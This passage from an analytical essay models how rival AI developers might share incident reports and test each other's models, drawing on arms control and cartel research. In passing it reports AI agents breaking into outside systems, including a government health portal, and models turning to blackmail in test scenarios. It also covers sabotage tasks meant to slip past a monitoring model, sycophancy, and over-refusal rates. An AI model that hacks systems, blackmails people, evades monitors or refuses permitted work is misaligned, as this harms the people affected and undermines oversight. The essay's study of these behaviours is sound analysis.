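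Google's silence is evidence against a strong chain reaction. The company learned of its own incidents just as OpenAI and Anthropic were disclosing theirs, and reporters soon knew that Irregular was the link, but Google said nothing for about seven weeks. It may have thought that exposure would harm it little more than disclosure, because the model had stopped by itself. If the harm from disclosing (F) is 10 and the harm from being exposed (S) is 20, a developer does better to keep quiet unless the chance of exposure is above 50%.

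These dates also suggest that rivals have more time to respond than A and B had in the example. Anthropic published nine days after OpenAI, before any journalist had reported Anthropic's incidents. If a developer usually has a week to confess after its rival does, it has much less reason to go first.

The Australian emails are the clearest sign that anyone feared another party's announcement. In them, government staff worried that OpenAI would reveal the Medicare breach before they were ready. The staff were not competing with OpenAI, but they had the same reason as a rival developer to care about timing. No comparable evidence shows what AI developers feared from each other. No developer publicly exposed a rival's incident in these cases, although the unnamed sources behind the press reports could have worked anywhere. The sequence also leaves out any incident that a developer found and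 kept hidden.

### Whether late disclosers fared worse

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained about the delay as well as the breach. "It took until September 10 before there was any notification at all," he said, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). His deputy called the impact relatively minor, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, and OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had seen patient records. The government still set up a taskforce and a forensic investigation. OpenAI's silence about the German wiki was also a large part of that story, and a congressman pointed out that the company had refused to say whether there were other cases like Hugging Face.

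But developers that disclosed early also came under political pressure. After OpenAI and Anthropic reported their incidents, Senator Bernie Sanders demanded that they pause development. Meta, which had confirmed its own incident only after a press report, soon received a letter about it from senators (Office of Senator Blunt Rochester, 2026). The letter called for federal testing standards and disclosure obligations for the industry, which might affect candid developers as much as others.

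F can also grow after the first announcement. A week after naming itself as the attacker, OpenAI added that its models had used four accounts on four other services. In August it published a longer report, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with the warnings the company had missed. A developer deciding whether to disclose has to guess what investigators will find later, and its lawyers will probably assume the findings will be as damaging as possible.

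The effect of delay is hard to separate from the other differences between the cases. The Medicare victim was a government, the German wiki story came from a company already in trouble over Hugging Face, and Google's model had stopped when it identified its targets as real. Google seems to have attracted less criticism than OpenAI despite staying silent for seven weeks, but the lack of damage could explain that. There are also no figures for the customers or revenue lost through any of these disclosures. The Medicare case supports the assumption that S is greater than F, since Albanese objected to the delay itself, but the cases are too few and too different to estimate either number.

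### Threats of sabotage between states

Governments could deter each other much more directly, by threatening to disable each other's AI projects. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that no major power would let a rival build a vastly more powerful AI. The rival could lose control of the system and put everyone's survival at risk, or keep control and dominate everyone else. States would therefore disable such a project before it succeeded. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The possible attacks range from covert sabotage to cyberattacks and, as a last resort, missile strikes on data centres.

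A threat of sabotage is easier to believe than a threat to publish a secret. If A withholds a report from B, B wouldn't obtain it by publishing its file on A. But a state that sabotages a dangerous project removes the thing it fears, so it may want to attack even after deterrence has failed.

However, this gives a state more reason to act early. Suppose an attack would certainly work, and the state would lose 10 by attacking but 1,000 if its rival succeeded. By the same reasoning as for disclosure, it should attack whenever it puts the rival's chance of success above 1%. Supporters of MAIM can reply that the rival knows this too and won't start the project. This reply holds only if the rival can show that its other AI work is harmless, since a threshold as low as 1% could cause many false alarms.

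*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that to make such a threat, states would need clear red lines that they can monitor, and the ability and will to attack. AI projects would need security strong enough to keep the technology from criminals and terrorists but weak enough to let rival governments watch and sabotage the work. Governments may also be too slow to develop the means to attack. But the paper notes that very large training runs could be relatively easy to sabotage, if dangerous systems turn out to need them. A defender of MAIM could add that even a moderate chance of losing an enormous investment might deter a government.

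*Against racing to AGI* (2025) is more sympathetic, and prefers deterrence to an arms race because deterrence would slow both sides down. But it warns that better surveillance and security could make covert sabotage impossible. If projects also became very resistant to cyberattacks, states could threaten each other only with missiles, which the paper considers dangerously unstable. While sabotage is still easy, though, each government may repeatedly sabotage the other's projects, including ones that pose no threat, if both are confident that neither would fire a missile over a damaged data centre.

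## Testing a rival's model without learning its secrets

A government can't tell whether a rival's AI project is dangerous unless it can see inside the project. Developers that test each other's models have a similar problem. To check whether developer A's model is safe, developer B has to use it, and B then also learns how capable it is. The harm to A from this capability leakage may outweigh the benefit of the test.

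Cross-testing mostly benefits the developer whose model is tested, because it learns about faults it had missed, whereas a developer that reports an incident mostly helps its partner. Suppose B tests A's model. The findings are worth 6 to A, the test uses staff time worth 2 to B, and B learns secrets that are worth 3 to B and make A lose 3. A comes out 3 ahead and B comes out 1 ahead, so both would agree to the test even if they never dealt with each other again.

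Suppose A restricts B's access so that B learns secrets worth only 1 but still finds the same faults. A gains 5 but B loses 1, so B will want something in return, most obviously a test of its own model. The better A protects its secrets, the more the arrangement depends on A returning the favour.

### From choosing a model to publishing the results

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in June and early July 2025, and both published their results on 27 August. OpenAI called it the "first major cross-lab exercise in safety and alignment testing", according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up For Research On Hallucinations, Jailbreaking*. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the work in detail. The procedure shows what information leaks at each step, though newer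 models have since replaced the ones tested.

Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other's AI*). All six were already on sale and anyone could pay to measure how capable they were, so choosing them gave away very little. An unreleased model would show a competitor what its rival was about to sell and how fast the rival was improving. But a warning about an unreleased model is more useful, because the owner can still delay the launch.

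Each company accessed the other's models through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send text to a model and get text back. An API user can't see the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. Anthropic also couldn't see the private reasoning that some OpenAI models write before they answer, so it had to leave out the tests that rely on it. This reasoning can help a tester judge whether a model did something harmful deliberately or by mistake, but a competitor could also use it to train its own model to reason in the same way.

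Information also leaks from B to A. B's test questions pass through A's servers, so A could read B's in-house tests, work out what B worries about, and train its next model to pass those tests. Anthropic had less to lose because it was already preparing to release several of its tests publicly.

Both companies then relaxed some of the safety filters that sit outside the model. When a filter blocks a dangerous request, the tester can't see how the model would have responded. With the filter off, B can see the model's own tendencies, but not how well the finished product protects people. Bowman and colleagues warn that many of their findings may not apply to ChatGPT for this reason. B may also see how well the model does dangerous work, such as hacking, that A's ordinary customers can't get it to do. If B repeats the tests with the filters on, it can work out which requests they block.

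For its largest test, Anthropic had a Claude-based agent play users and invent situations for the OpenAI models. The agent started from 250 written instructions and produced about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. A second Claude model scored the transcripts, which usually didn't identify the model being tested, and researchers also read some of them. If these totals are per model, as they seem to be, each OpenAI model wrote about 26,000 replies.

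A competitor could use such replies for distillation, which means training a cheaper model to imitate a stronger one. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) calls this "the quiet obstacle" to cross-testing. The obstacle was probably small in 2025, since a large business customer could easily buy more than 26,000 replies from the same models. Distillation is a more serious worry if the tester gets access to an unreleased model or its private reasoning.

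Some safety tests also measure capability directly. In SHADE-Arena, a set of tests, a model has to complete an ordinary task and a harmful secret one without a monitoring model noticing. The Claude models were much better at this subtle sabotage than OpenAI's. But Anthropic also measured how often each model completed the ordinary task, and concluded that most of the gap came from how capable the models were with Anthropic's software. Without that measurement, it could easily have mistaken a less capable model for a safer one. Promising to run only safety tests therefore doesn't prevent a tester from learning about a rival's capability.

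The companies exchanged results before publishing them, to reduce the risk of serious misunderstandings. The owner then learns its model's faults and how good the tester's methods are. The tester could hold back the worst fault, either to use later in advertising its own model or to keep as a damaging secret. The owner could check for this by giving the tester a model with five planted faults. If the tester reports only two, it is either careless or hiding something, though the owner may not be able to tell which.

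Publishing the results makes it harder for either company to hide a bad one. It also removes most of the leverage each company gains from holding the other's results. The companies had already released newer models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, when the reports came out, which probably made publication less embarrassing. In a covert arrangement the results would stay unpublished, so each company could still use them against its rival.

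### What the companies found in 2025

Anthropic found no badly misaligned model from either company. It judged o3 and o4-mini to be as well aligned as its own models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help simulated users with harmful requests, including ones about drugs and weapons, often without any pretext. Every model except o3 was sycophantic to some degree, and all of them sometimes encouraged users who seemed delusional.

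The numbers were less reliable than these judgements. In one set of scenarios, o3 used blackmail in 9% of samples and o4-mini in 1%, but Anthropic had altered the scenarios for these two models, so their rates can't be compared with other models' rates. o3 wrongly refused harmless requests in about 4% of the difficult conversations, compared with less than 1% for Claude Sonnet 4. In a separate automated test, where another Claude agent chose its own lines of attack, o3 did not appear any safer than the Claude models.

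OpenAI reported that the two Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in tests of whether models make up facts. OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, refused much less often but got more answers wrong. The Claude models followed their developers' instructions well when a user tried to override those instructions, but the OpenAI reasoning models were better at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's training.

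A rival can also test a model badly without meaning to. Anthropic had built its testing software for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors using tools in about 6% of all transcripts. Bowman and colleagues thought their own set-up almost certainly caused these errors. A developer would quickly spot this kind of problem when testing its own model, but an outsider could report it as a weakness in the model.

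Anthropic still thought the exercise was useful. OpenAI's results gave it new evidence about problems it was working on, and Anthropic's later tests of Claude Opus 4.1 found significant progress on misuse and moderate progress on sycophancy. Anthropic was already working on both, so it's hard to know how much OpenAI's results contributed. Bowman and colleagues expected such exercises to remain a small part of their testing because they take so much organising. They thought publishing tests for anyone to use would often work better.

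The companies' commercial relations worsened between the tests and the reports. At the beginning of August 2025, WIRED reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude. Anthropic confirmed this, saying that OpenAI's technical staff had broken its terms of service by using its coding tools, but said it would continue to give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. So a developer can shut a rival out commercially and still let it run safety tests, but the tester then depends on its rival to decide whether a use is commercial or for safety testing.

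### How much inspection a rival will accept

Safety testing can help A find faults in its own model, in which case A wants B to succeed. It can also show B whether A is keeping a promise, such as not to release a model that fails certain tests. In that case, A may have something to hide, and B needs to see much more.

Governments face this second problem when they negotiate limits on weapons. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the main obstacle is monitoring. Each side must see enough to know the other isn't cheating, but what it sees may also help it win a war. If monitoring thorough enough to catch cheating would reveal too much, the two sides can't reach an agreement, even though both would be better off with fewer weapons.

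Coe and Vaynman find that this trade-off undermined arms control in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and between the superpowers in the Cold War. They calculate that these three cases account for almost 40% of global arming over the past two centuries. Iraq is perhaps the clearest case. Inspectors who could search anywhere for banned weapons would also have learned much about the security services that protected Saddam Hussein, and the United States wanted him removed.

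The same thing could happen between AI developers. Suppose developers A and B agree not to release models that fail certain tests, and the pact is worth 4 a quarter to A before accounting for any secrets that testing leaks. A could gain 2 by secretly breaking the pact but would lose 10 if B found out, so B needs at least a 20% chance of catching A to deter it.

| What B can examine | Chance of catching A | A's loss from leakage | Result |
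|---|---|---|---|
| Public API | 5% | 0.5 | A breaks the pact |
| API and private reasoning | 15% | 3 | A breaks the pact |
| Training records and internal logs | 40% | 6 | A refuses the inspection |

None of these levels of access works. If B improved its tests so that the second row gave it a 25% chance, A would keep its promise and still gain 1 a quarter. Something like this happened in arms control once satellites could count missile silos from space. The United States and the Soviet Union could then verify much of their 1972 missile agreement without sending inspectors to each other's bases.

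A's net loss from leakage also depends on what A learns about B. Two developers at about the same level might each gain roughly as much as they lose, and both could pull ahead of a third. A developer with a clear lead would lose more than it gained and so have more reason to refuse, much like the steelmaker Quanex.

The comparison with weapons probably exaggerates the danger for companies. B can't use what it learns to destroy A, and a leaked measurement of one model loses most of its value when the next model comes out. But training methods stay useful for longer, and a tester checking how A monitors its models during training may have to see those methods. In a Reuters report from October 2026, which The Indian Express ran as *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, someone familiar with past reviews said that the information needed to judge a model's risk can overlap with what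 developers consider crucial intellectual property.

In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied when the United States has helped other nuclear states, including rivals, with technology that prevents accidental or unauthorised detonations. One such technology is the permissive action link, a lock that stops anyone from arming a warhead without the right code.

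Ding argues that much depends on how complex the technology is. A general description may be enough to pass on a simple idea, and American officials spoke publicly about the basic principle of these locks in the early 1960s, partly so that the Soviet Union would adopt them. A more advanced lock has to fit closely with the warhead's design, so engineers from the two countries would have to discuss it at length, and each side could learn how the other's weapons work. Ding says such help requires a level of trust that scientists can build by working together for years, as American and Russian weapons scientists did after the Cold War.

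If developer B gives its rival, A, a published test, A can run it alone, so B never needs access to A's model. This may help A a lot, but it doesn't verify anything, because A could leave out the results it didn't like. If B wants to help A find out why a model fails the test, or whether A's monitoring would catch the model in time, the two teams may need to discuss training methods in detail.

If Ding's argument carries over to AI, the 2025 exercise should have made deeper access easier for developers to agree on. The next publicly known attempt was more formal but offered about as little access as the first.

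### The 2026 negotiations

On 21 September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported, based on one unnamed person's account, that the two companies had discussed another round of tests. Earlier in the year, the companies and their lawyers had discussed a legally binding agreement to look for vulnerabilities and dangers in each other's models, according to *Information：OpenAI與Anthropic擬相互壓力測試 找出模型潛在漏洞*, a summary on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Each would have had API access to the other's commercial models but not to unreleased ones, and each promised not to keep the other's data. Neither company commented.

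Reports over the next few days disagreed about whether the deal was still being negotiated. On 22 September, Rai (2026) described ongoing negotiations in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*. Two days later, Ehsan wrote that the companies had "quietly killed" the deal. His source was a podcast, The AI Daily Brief, which had summarised the reporting and said that the companies abandoned the deal "for unknown reasons". The headline of a short item from the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻, *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, said the companies were in talks, but the text said they had talked earlier in the year.

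The original report is less definite than either version. The Information said in its headline that the companies "neared" a deal, and in its introduction placed the idea in "the recent past", before that summer's security incidents. AzerNEWS's *OpenAI said to have been nearing AI deal with Anthropic* said it was unclear whether they had finalised the agreement before those incidents. So the companies probably came close to a deal by early summer, but it is not publicly known whether they signed it, let it lapse or meant to return to it. Neither company seems to have announced such an agreement since.

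There is even less evidence about why a deal might have failed. Ehsan suggests lawyers would worry about exposing trade secrets and about creating written proof that a developer knew of a danger before releasing a model. Both are plausible reasons to hesitate, but the reporting doesn't show that either stopped this deal. The summer's break-ins could have made the companies more cautious about each other or given them more reason to finish the deal.

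The draft still shows what the companies were willing to consider. They apparently didn't want to show each other unreleased models, even under a contract that either could have enforced in court. OpenAI later agreed to give more access to outsiders that don't compete with it. ITPro reported in November 2026 that it would let four independent evaluators see model checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training), source code and training data. This fits Coe and Vaynman's argument, since access is much less dangerous when the inspector isn't a rival. However, OpenAI was also under far more political pressure by November than when the lawyers were talking.

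In September Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI through SpaceX, proposed that xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four leading Chinese companies test each other's models before release, according to La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos*. He compared the current system to students marking their own homework. Testing before release would give a model's developer time to fix faults, but it would also give every competitor an early look at the product. Musk acknowledged that the other developers had not agreed.

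In July, he had made the more modest suggestion that the leading companies at least hold a call every few weeks to discuss safety and security problems (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*). Such a call would be closer to incident-sharing. Because each developer would choose what to mention, it could reveal less about a model than a test does, but the others would have no way to check what was left out. In November, companies were still doing much of their safety testing in-house, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

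### Limiting what the tester can learn

Developers could try to make B's tests more informative without letting B learn much more about how A's model works. The 2026 draft relied on a narrow API and a promise not to keep data. Secure hardware and cryptography could add protection, though the draft seems to have included neither.

| Method | What it protects | What B still can't verify |
|---|---|---|
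| Narrow API | Weights, training methods and often private reasoning | Whether A's customers get the same model |
| No-retention clause | Some protection against later use of test data | Whether A deleted B's test questions |
| Secure hardware | A's weights and B's test questions | Whether A's customers get the same model |
| Cryptographic proof | A's weights | How the model behaves outside the tests |

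With a narrow API, B sends questions to A's server and has to trust that the model answering them is the one A sells. A could supply a more cautious version for the test, much as some carmakers programmed engines to pollute less during emissions checks. B could check by opening an ordinary account under another name and comparing the answers. This is harder if A has switched off its filters for the official test, because B would then expect some differences even if the model were the same.

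Under a no-retention clause, a company breaches the contract if it collects its rival's replies and trains on them. But researchers can still remember what they saw, and the clause gives neither company a way to confirm that the other has deleted everything. If the companies later disagree about a result, they may no longer have the transcripts needed to settle it.

The clause might also conflict with other safety measures. In August 2026, Anthropic said it planned to require 30-day data retention on its most capable models because it needed the records to detect attacks spread over many requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). If the promise not to keep data covered OpenAI's test questions, Anthropic would have had to exempt OpenAI from this rule or leave those models out of the testing. An exempt account with relaxed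 filters would be a very attractive target for hackers.

A and B could instead use secure hardware. Some chips can run a program in a sealed area that even the machine's owner can't read, then sign a statement identifying the program they ran. A could load its encrypted model and B its encrypted tests, and the chip would release only the agreed scores, without revealing the weights to B or the questions to A. Both companies would have to trust the chip's manufacturer and believe that nobody had found a way to break into the sealed area.

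Scores alone may not be enough, though. Anthropic's researchers read transcripts and learned that GPT-4o and o3 were failing partly because of Anthropic's own software. If they had seen only a score, they might have attributed the failures entirely to the models. The companies could agree to release a small random sample of transcripts as well, which would help B catch such errors but leak more information.

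A could use cryptography to commit to a model without revealing it. A would first publish a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the weights that would change if the weights did. For any reply, it could then produce a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical demonstration that the model with that fingerprint produced the reply. B would learn nothing else about the weights from the proof. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reported producing such a proof in under 15 minutes for a model with 13 billion weights. The largest commercial models are probably much bigger and would take longer.

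Even at 15 minutes each, proving 26,000 replies would take one machine about nine months, but B needs proofs for only a random sample. Suppose A secretly used a different model for a tenth of the replies. If B demanded proofs for 30 chosen at random, it would have about a 96% chance of picking at least one that A couldn't prove, and the proofs would take less than eight hours. B could also request proofs for replies it had bought through an ordinary account, to check that customers were getting the model it had tested.

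But B would still be testing only the model that A chose to commit to, and A could be running a more capable one internally without telling B. These methods also don't examine the environment in which A runs its models. At the time of the break-ins during Irregular's tests, Anthropic wrongly believed that its models had no internet access. A rival testing the same models through an API could have missed that mistake, even with perfect proof of which model was answering.

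## How long a secret arrangement can be expected to last

Better tests make cheating easier to notice, but that deters a developer only if it expects the arrangement to last. A covert arrangement can end even if nobody cheats. An employee might expose it, or one developer might pull so far ahead that it no longer needs its partner. Both risks make future reports worth less today, just as impatience does, so the effective discount factor is a product:

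δ = (today's value of a payoff next quarter) × (chance that nobody exposes the arrangement by then) × (chance that the race is still undecided)

Suppose 40 people at developers A and B know about the arrangement, and each has a 1% chance of revealing it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that all 40 keep quiet for a year is 0.99⁴⁰, or 67%. The chance of exposure is therefore 33% a year, or 9.6% a quarter. Suppose also that there is a 25% chance each quarter that one developer gains a decisive lead, and that a payoff next quarter is worth 95% of the same payoff today. Then

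δ = 0.95 × 0.904 × 0.75 ≈ 0.64

If B has a 20% chance of noticing a withheld report (q = 0.2), A shares only when δ is at least 0.71, the threshold for repeated dealing worked out earlier. δ is below that here, so A withholds. Even if both developers always kept their word, the arrangement would last only about nine months on average.

These inputs are illustrative, so comparing their effects is more useful than the 0.64 itself. The race lowers δ more than the leaks do. Eliminating leaks would still leave δ just short of the threshold, while eliminating the race would raise it to 0.86. A would share if the quarterly chance of a decisive lead were below about 17%. Ordinary impatience has little effect, since raising the 0.95 to 0.98 increases δ only to 0.66.

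Leaks become more important as more people learn the secret. The table keeps the other inputs the same.

| People who know | Chance of exposure within a year | Effective δ | Lowest q at which A shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.69 | 22% |
| 40 | 33% | 0.64 | 28% |
| 100 | 63% | 0.55 | 40% |
| 200 | 87% | 0.43 | 66% |

Exposure may also harm A directly. A can't avoid this by leaving, because the 40 people will still know what it did, so the risk gives A little reason to quit but a strong reason not to join. If both developers always shared, the arrangement would be worth about 11 to A. With later losses discounted, the risk of exposure is equivalent to a 64% chance of exposure today, so A should join only if it would lose less than about 17 from exposure. In the earlier example, a developer lost 40 when somebody else exposed an incident it had hidden, and A wouldn't join if exposure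 of the pact would do similar damage.

### How often people reveal secrets

The 1% figure is the hardest of these inputs to justify. The best-known attempt to measure such a rate is *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016). Grimes wanted to show that a very large conspiracy, such as a faked moon landing, would soon come to light. In his model, every insider has the same small chance of leaking each year, leaks happen independently, and a single leak ends the secret.

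Grimes estimated the chance of exposure from three real scandals. In the PRISM programme, the US National Security Agency (NSA) collected internet users' data. In the Tuskegee study, US health officials left black men with syphilis untreated to observe the disease. At the FBI's forensic laboratory, staff used unsound methods that helped convict innocent people. Grimes assumed that the probability of exposure had reached at least one half by the time each scandal came out.

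| Scandal | People counted | Years until exposure | Chance of a leak per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 0.0004% |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 0.0004% |
| FBI laboratory | 500 | 6 | 0.02% |

Even at the FBI's rate, 40 people would have only about a 1% chance of exposing an arrangement in a year. δ would then depend almost entirely on the race rather than on leaks.

But Grimes chose his headcounts to make conspirators look as discreet as possible. He counted everyone at the NSA, although he thought far fewer people knew about PRISM. He notes that 28 FBI agents were involved in the discredited hair analysis. If only those 28 could have exposed the problem, the same calculation gives 0.44% per person per year, and 40 such people would have a 16% chance of exposing a secret within a year. The PRISM case would give 1% only if about 12 people knew enough to reveal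 it, which seems too few.

Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, points out that all three secrets came out, so the sample leaves out undiscovered conspiracies. This makes the estimated leak rate too high, while counting everyone at an agency as knowing the secret makes it too low, and nobody knows which error is larger.

Hagen also objects, drawing on the philosopher M Dentith, that the people who exposed these scandals had not taken part in them. Edward Snowden, Peter Buxtun and Frederic Whitehurst each worked for or with the institution involved and found out what others were doing. An arrangement that only a few security chiefs are supposed to know about could be exposed in the same way. An engineer at B might wonder why her manager ordered a fix for a fault that nobody at B had reported, and eventually work out where the warning came from.

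Hagen also argues that a leak doesn't always end a conspiracy. People may not believe the leaker, and a secret may only have to last until the conspirators have what they want. If a warning prevents an accident in March, exposure of the arrangement in September doesn't undo that. A single rumour wouldn't necessarily stop A and B from exchanging reports, but they might have to lie to journalists to keep the arrangement secret, and those lies would make later exposure more damaging.

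Insiders' willingness to talk probably also changes over time. An article in Little Atoms criticized Grimes for keeping each person's chance of leaking constant when some secrets matter less after a few years. Among AI staff, the chance might jump when someone resigns, loses a job or sees an accident that a report could have prevented. If a serious accident raised each insider's chance of talking to 5% in the following quarter, the chance that at least one of the 40 would talk in that quarter would be 87%. Grimes's model treats insiders as independent, but an accident affects all of them at once.

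Staff turnover adds to the number of people who know. If 8 of the 40 insiders leave each year and their replacements learn about the arrangement, 64 people know after three years. The chance of exposure over those three years is about 79%, compared with 70% if the number stays at 40. Grimes's original formula was wrong for groups that change in size. It implied that the chance that a secret had already come out could fall as insiders died, but that chance can only rise or level off. A reader pointed out the flaw (PLOS ONE, *Reader Comments*, 2016). *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) fixed it without changing the results for groups of constant size. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) used the corrected approach for a group that grows.

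### Leaks from AI companies

AI companies do not seem to keep secrets especially well. OpenAI said the talks about a standards body began with Demis Hassabis's proposal in July 2026, and unnamed sources revealed them in September, after about two months out of the press. If 60 people knew about the talks (an invented number) and the chance of exposure had reached one half by then, as in Grimes's method, each person's chance of talking would be roughly 7% a year, well above the 1% in the example.

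That is probably too high for a covert pact. The companies were discussing something respectable, and OpenAI had already said publicly that it wanted to develop standards with its rivals, so the sources had less reason to keep quiet. People in a covert pact might fear losing their jobs or facing legal trouble if it came out.

Unnamed sources also supplied several of that year's other stories, including those about the break-in by a Meta model and the draft cross-testing contract between OpenAI and Anthropic. As with Grimes's scandals, these are only the secrets that came out, so we can't use them to work out what proportion of secrets do. But the draft contract is a warning for anyone planning a covert arrangement, because one person was enough to reveal its main terms.

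An employee can resign and warn the public about AI without revealing anything confidential. But such warnings may show that some insiders no longer feel bound by loyalty to the company, and those people may be more likely to reveal secrets later.

Legal protection for whistleblowers would presumably make leaks more common. If it raised each insider's chance of talking from 1% to 2% a year, δ in the running example would fall to 0.58. A would then share only if B had at least a 36% chance of noticing a withheld report, up from 28%.

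However, people who can talk safely may also reveal incidents that A has hidden from B. Suppose the same 40 people know about such an incident, and the original 20% chance that B notices includes the chance that one of them talks. Doubling their chance of talking then raises q from 20% to about 28%. The covert arrangement is no closer to working, because the q it needs has risen by about as much.

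The same change would help a confidential arrangement, because its existence is already public and revealing it cannot end the arrangement. Its δ stays at about 0.71, so it needs a q of just over 20% and now has 28%. Whistleblowers could therefore make confidential arrangements easier to enforce but shorten covert ones.

### How long cartels survive

Price-fixing cartels offer much better evidence about how long rivals can cooperate in secret. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviewed many studies and found that cartels lasted about five years on average. Many broke up within a year, many others lasted between five and ten years, and some lasted for decades.

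An arrangement that lasts five years on average has about a 5% chance of ending each quarter. If A and B could expect theirs to last that long, δ would be 0.90, and A would share even if B had only about a 5% chance of noticing a withheld report.

But the average is a poor guide to any particular arrangement. Suppose half of all arrangements are fragile and last two quarters on average, while the other half are sturdy and last 38. The overall average is again five years. At the start A can't tell which kind it has joined, but if the arrangement survives for a year, the chance that it is sturdy rises from 50% to about 93%. The partners might therefore want to share reports of only minor incidents in the first year.

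Levenstein and Suslow found that cartels only occasionally broke up because of cheating, although theorists have concentrated on it. The most common causes were new competitors and disputes over how to adapt the agreement when conditions changed. New competitors may be less of a threat to an arrangement between AI developers, because high prices attract them to a cartel's market and sharing incident reports doesn't obviously raise prices. But AI developers could easily have disputes over adapting their agreement. If A has six serious incidents in a year and B has one, A may feel that it is giving away far more than it receives, even if B reports everything.

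Successful cartels worked hard at organisation. Many had members report regularly to each other or to a third party, and some had senior executives set policy while lower-level managers handled the monitoring. These practices raise q, but they also increase the number of people who know the secret. In the running example, telling 60 more people would help only if it raised q by more than 12 percentage points.

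*Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2010) studies 81 international cartels that American or European authorities convicted since 1990. It estimates how different features changed the chance that a surviving cartel would end in a given year, and separates "death by antitrust" from "natural death", such as collapse from cheating, quarrels or new competitors.

One third of the cartels had a plan for compensating members whose sales differed from their agreed share, and the cartels with such a plan were significantly less likely to break up. AI developers could do something similar. If B had no useful incidents to report this year, it could lend A some testing staff instead, which might settle the quarrel over one developer sharing six incidents and the other sharing one.

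Cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to break up on their own. Retaliation may not have caused the breakups, since a cartel already in trouble has more cheating to punish. Still, the pattern casts some doubt on the grim trigger, the rule that one withheld report ends all sharing. An arrangement may rarely last long if its members have to carry out their threats.

The authorities became a larger threat to cartels after 1995, when they stepped up enforcement against international ones. The chance of a cartel ending from any cause then rose significantly. The turning point came when Mark Whitacre, an executive at the American company Archer Daniels Midland, helped the FBI break up a cartel in lysine, an additive for animal feed. One insider was enough to expose the cartel, as Grimes's model assumes, although Whitacre went to investigators instead of the public.

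Even so, Zhou notes in *Evaluating Leniency* that the 1990s cartels in Levenstein and Suslow's sample took eight years on average to break up. That may not mean five years is too short an estimate, because every cartel in the sample was eventually caught. The sample leaves out long-lived cartels that nobody discovered, which makes the average too low, and probably also leaves out cartels that collapsed after a few months and left little evidence, which makes it too high. Levenstein and Suslow warn that nobody knows whether undetected cartels resemble the ones that prosecutors find.

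### When a race is nearly over

Cartel members usually expect to be selling much the same product in five years, but AI developers may expect one of them to win a lasting advantage well before then. Researchers have built several models of how this expectation affects developers' behaviour.

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models developers competing in pairs to finish a fixed number of steps. A careful developer pays for safety precautions at every step, while a careless one skips them and moves faster but risks a disaster that wipes out its gains. Developers earn small rewards along the way, and the first to finish wins a large prize, which the two split if they finish together. In a simulated population, developers then tend to copy whoever is doing best.

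The table assumes that careless developers move 1.5 times as fast as careful ones and have a 60% chance of disaster. In a short race, the prize far outweighs the small rewards and the cost of precautions, so the table leaves both out. It shows average payoffs per round, where 1 is the prize divided by the number of rounds a careful developer needs to finish. The row player's payoff comes first.

| | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
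|---|---|---|
| **Careful** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.6 |
| **Careless** | 0.6, 0 | 0.3, 0.3 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma, so two selfish developers would both be careless.

If careless developers are s times as fast as careful ones, the group does better with everyone careful when the chance of disaster is above 1 − 1/s, which is 33% here. But carefulness spreads through the population only when that chance is above 1 − 1/(3s), or 78%. Between 33% and 78%, developers drift into carelessness against their common interest. Adding teams widens this range.

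Some of the simulated players are careful in the first round and then copy their rival's previous move. This reciprocity can sustain cooperation in a long race. It fails in a short one, because by the time a careful developer can respond, its careless rival may already have gained most of its lead or won. In a later version of the model, from *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), the finish is uncertain, as in the example of A and B, because the race has a fixed chance of continuing after each round. A 75% chance, for instance, gives four rounds on average. Reciprocity doesn't make this race any safer either.

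The models assume that a careful developer gets no prize when its careless rival has a disaster, which may make carelessness look better than it is. If the careful developer won the whole prize in those cases, it would average 0.6 against a careless rival in the example above, twice what it would get by being careless too. The models also use simulated players who copy success, not data about real companies, so they are more useful for showing how a short race could undermine cooperation than for predicting whether it will.

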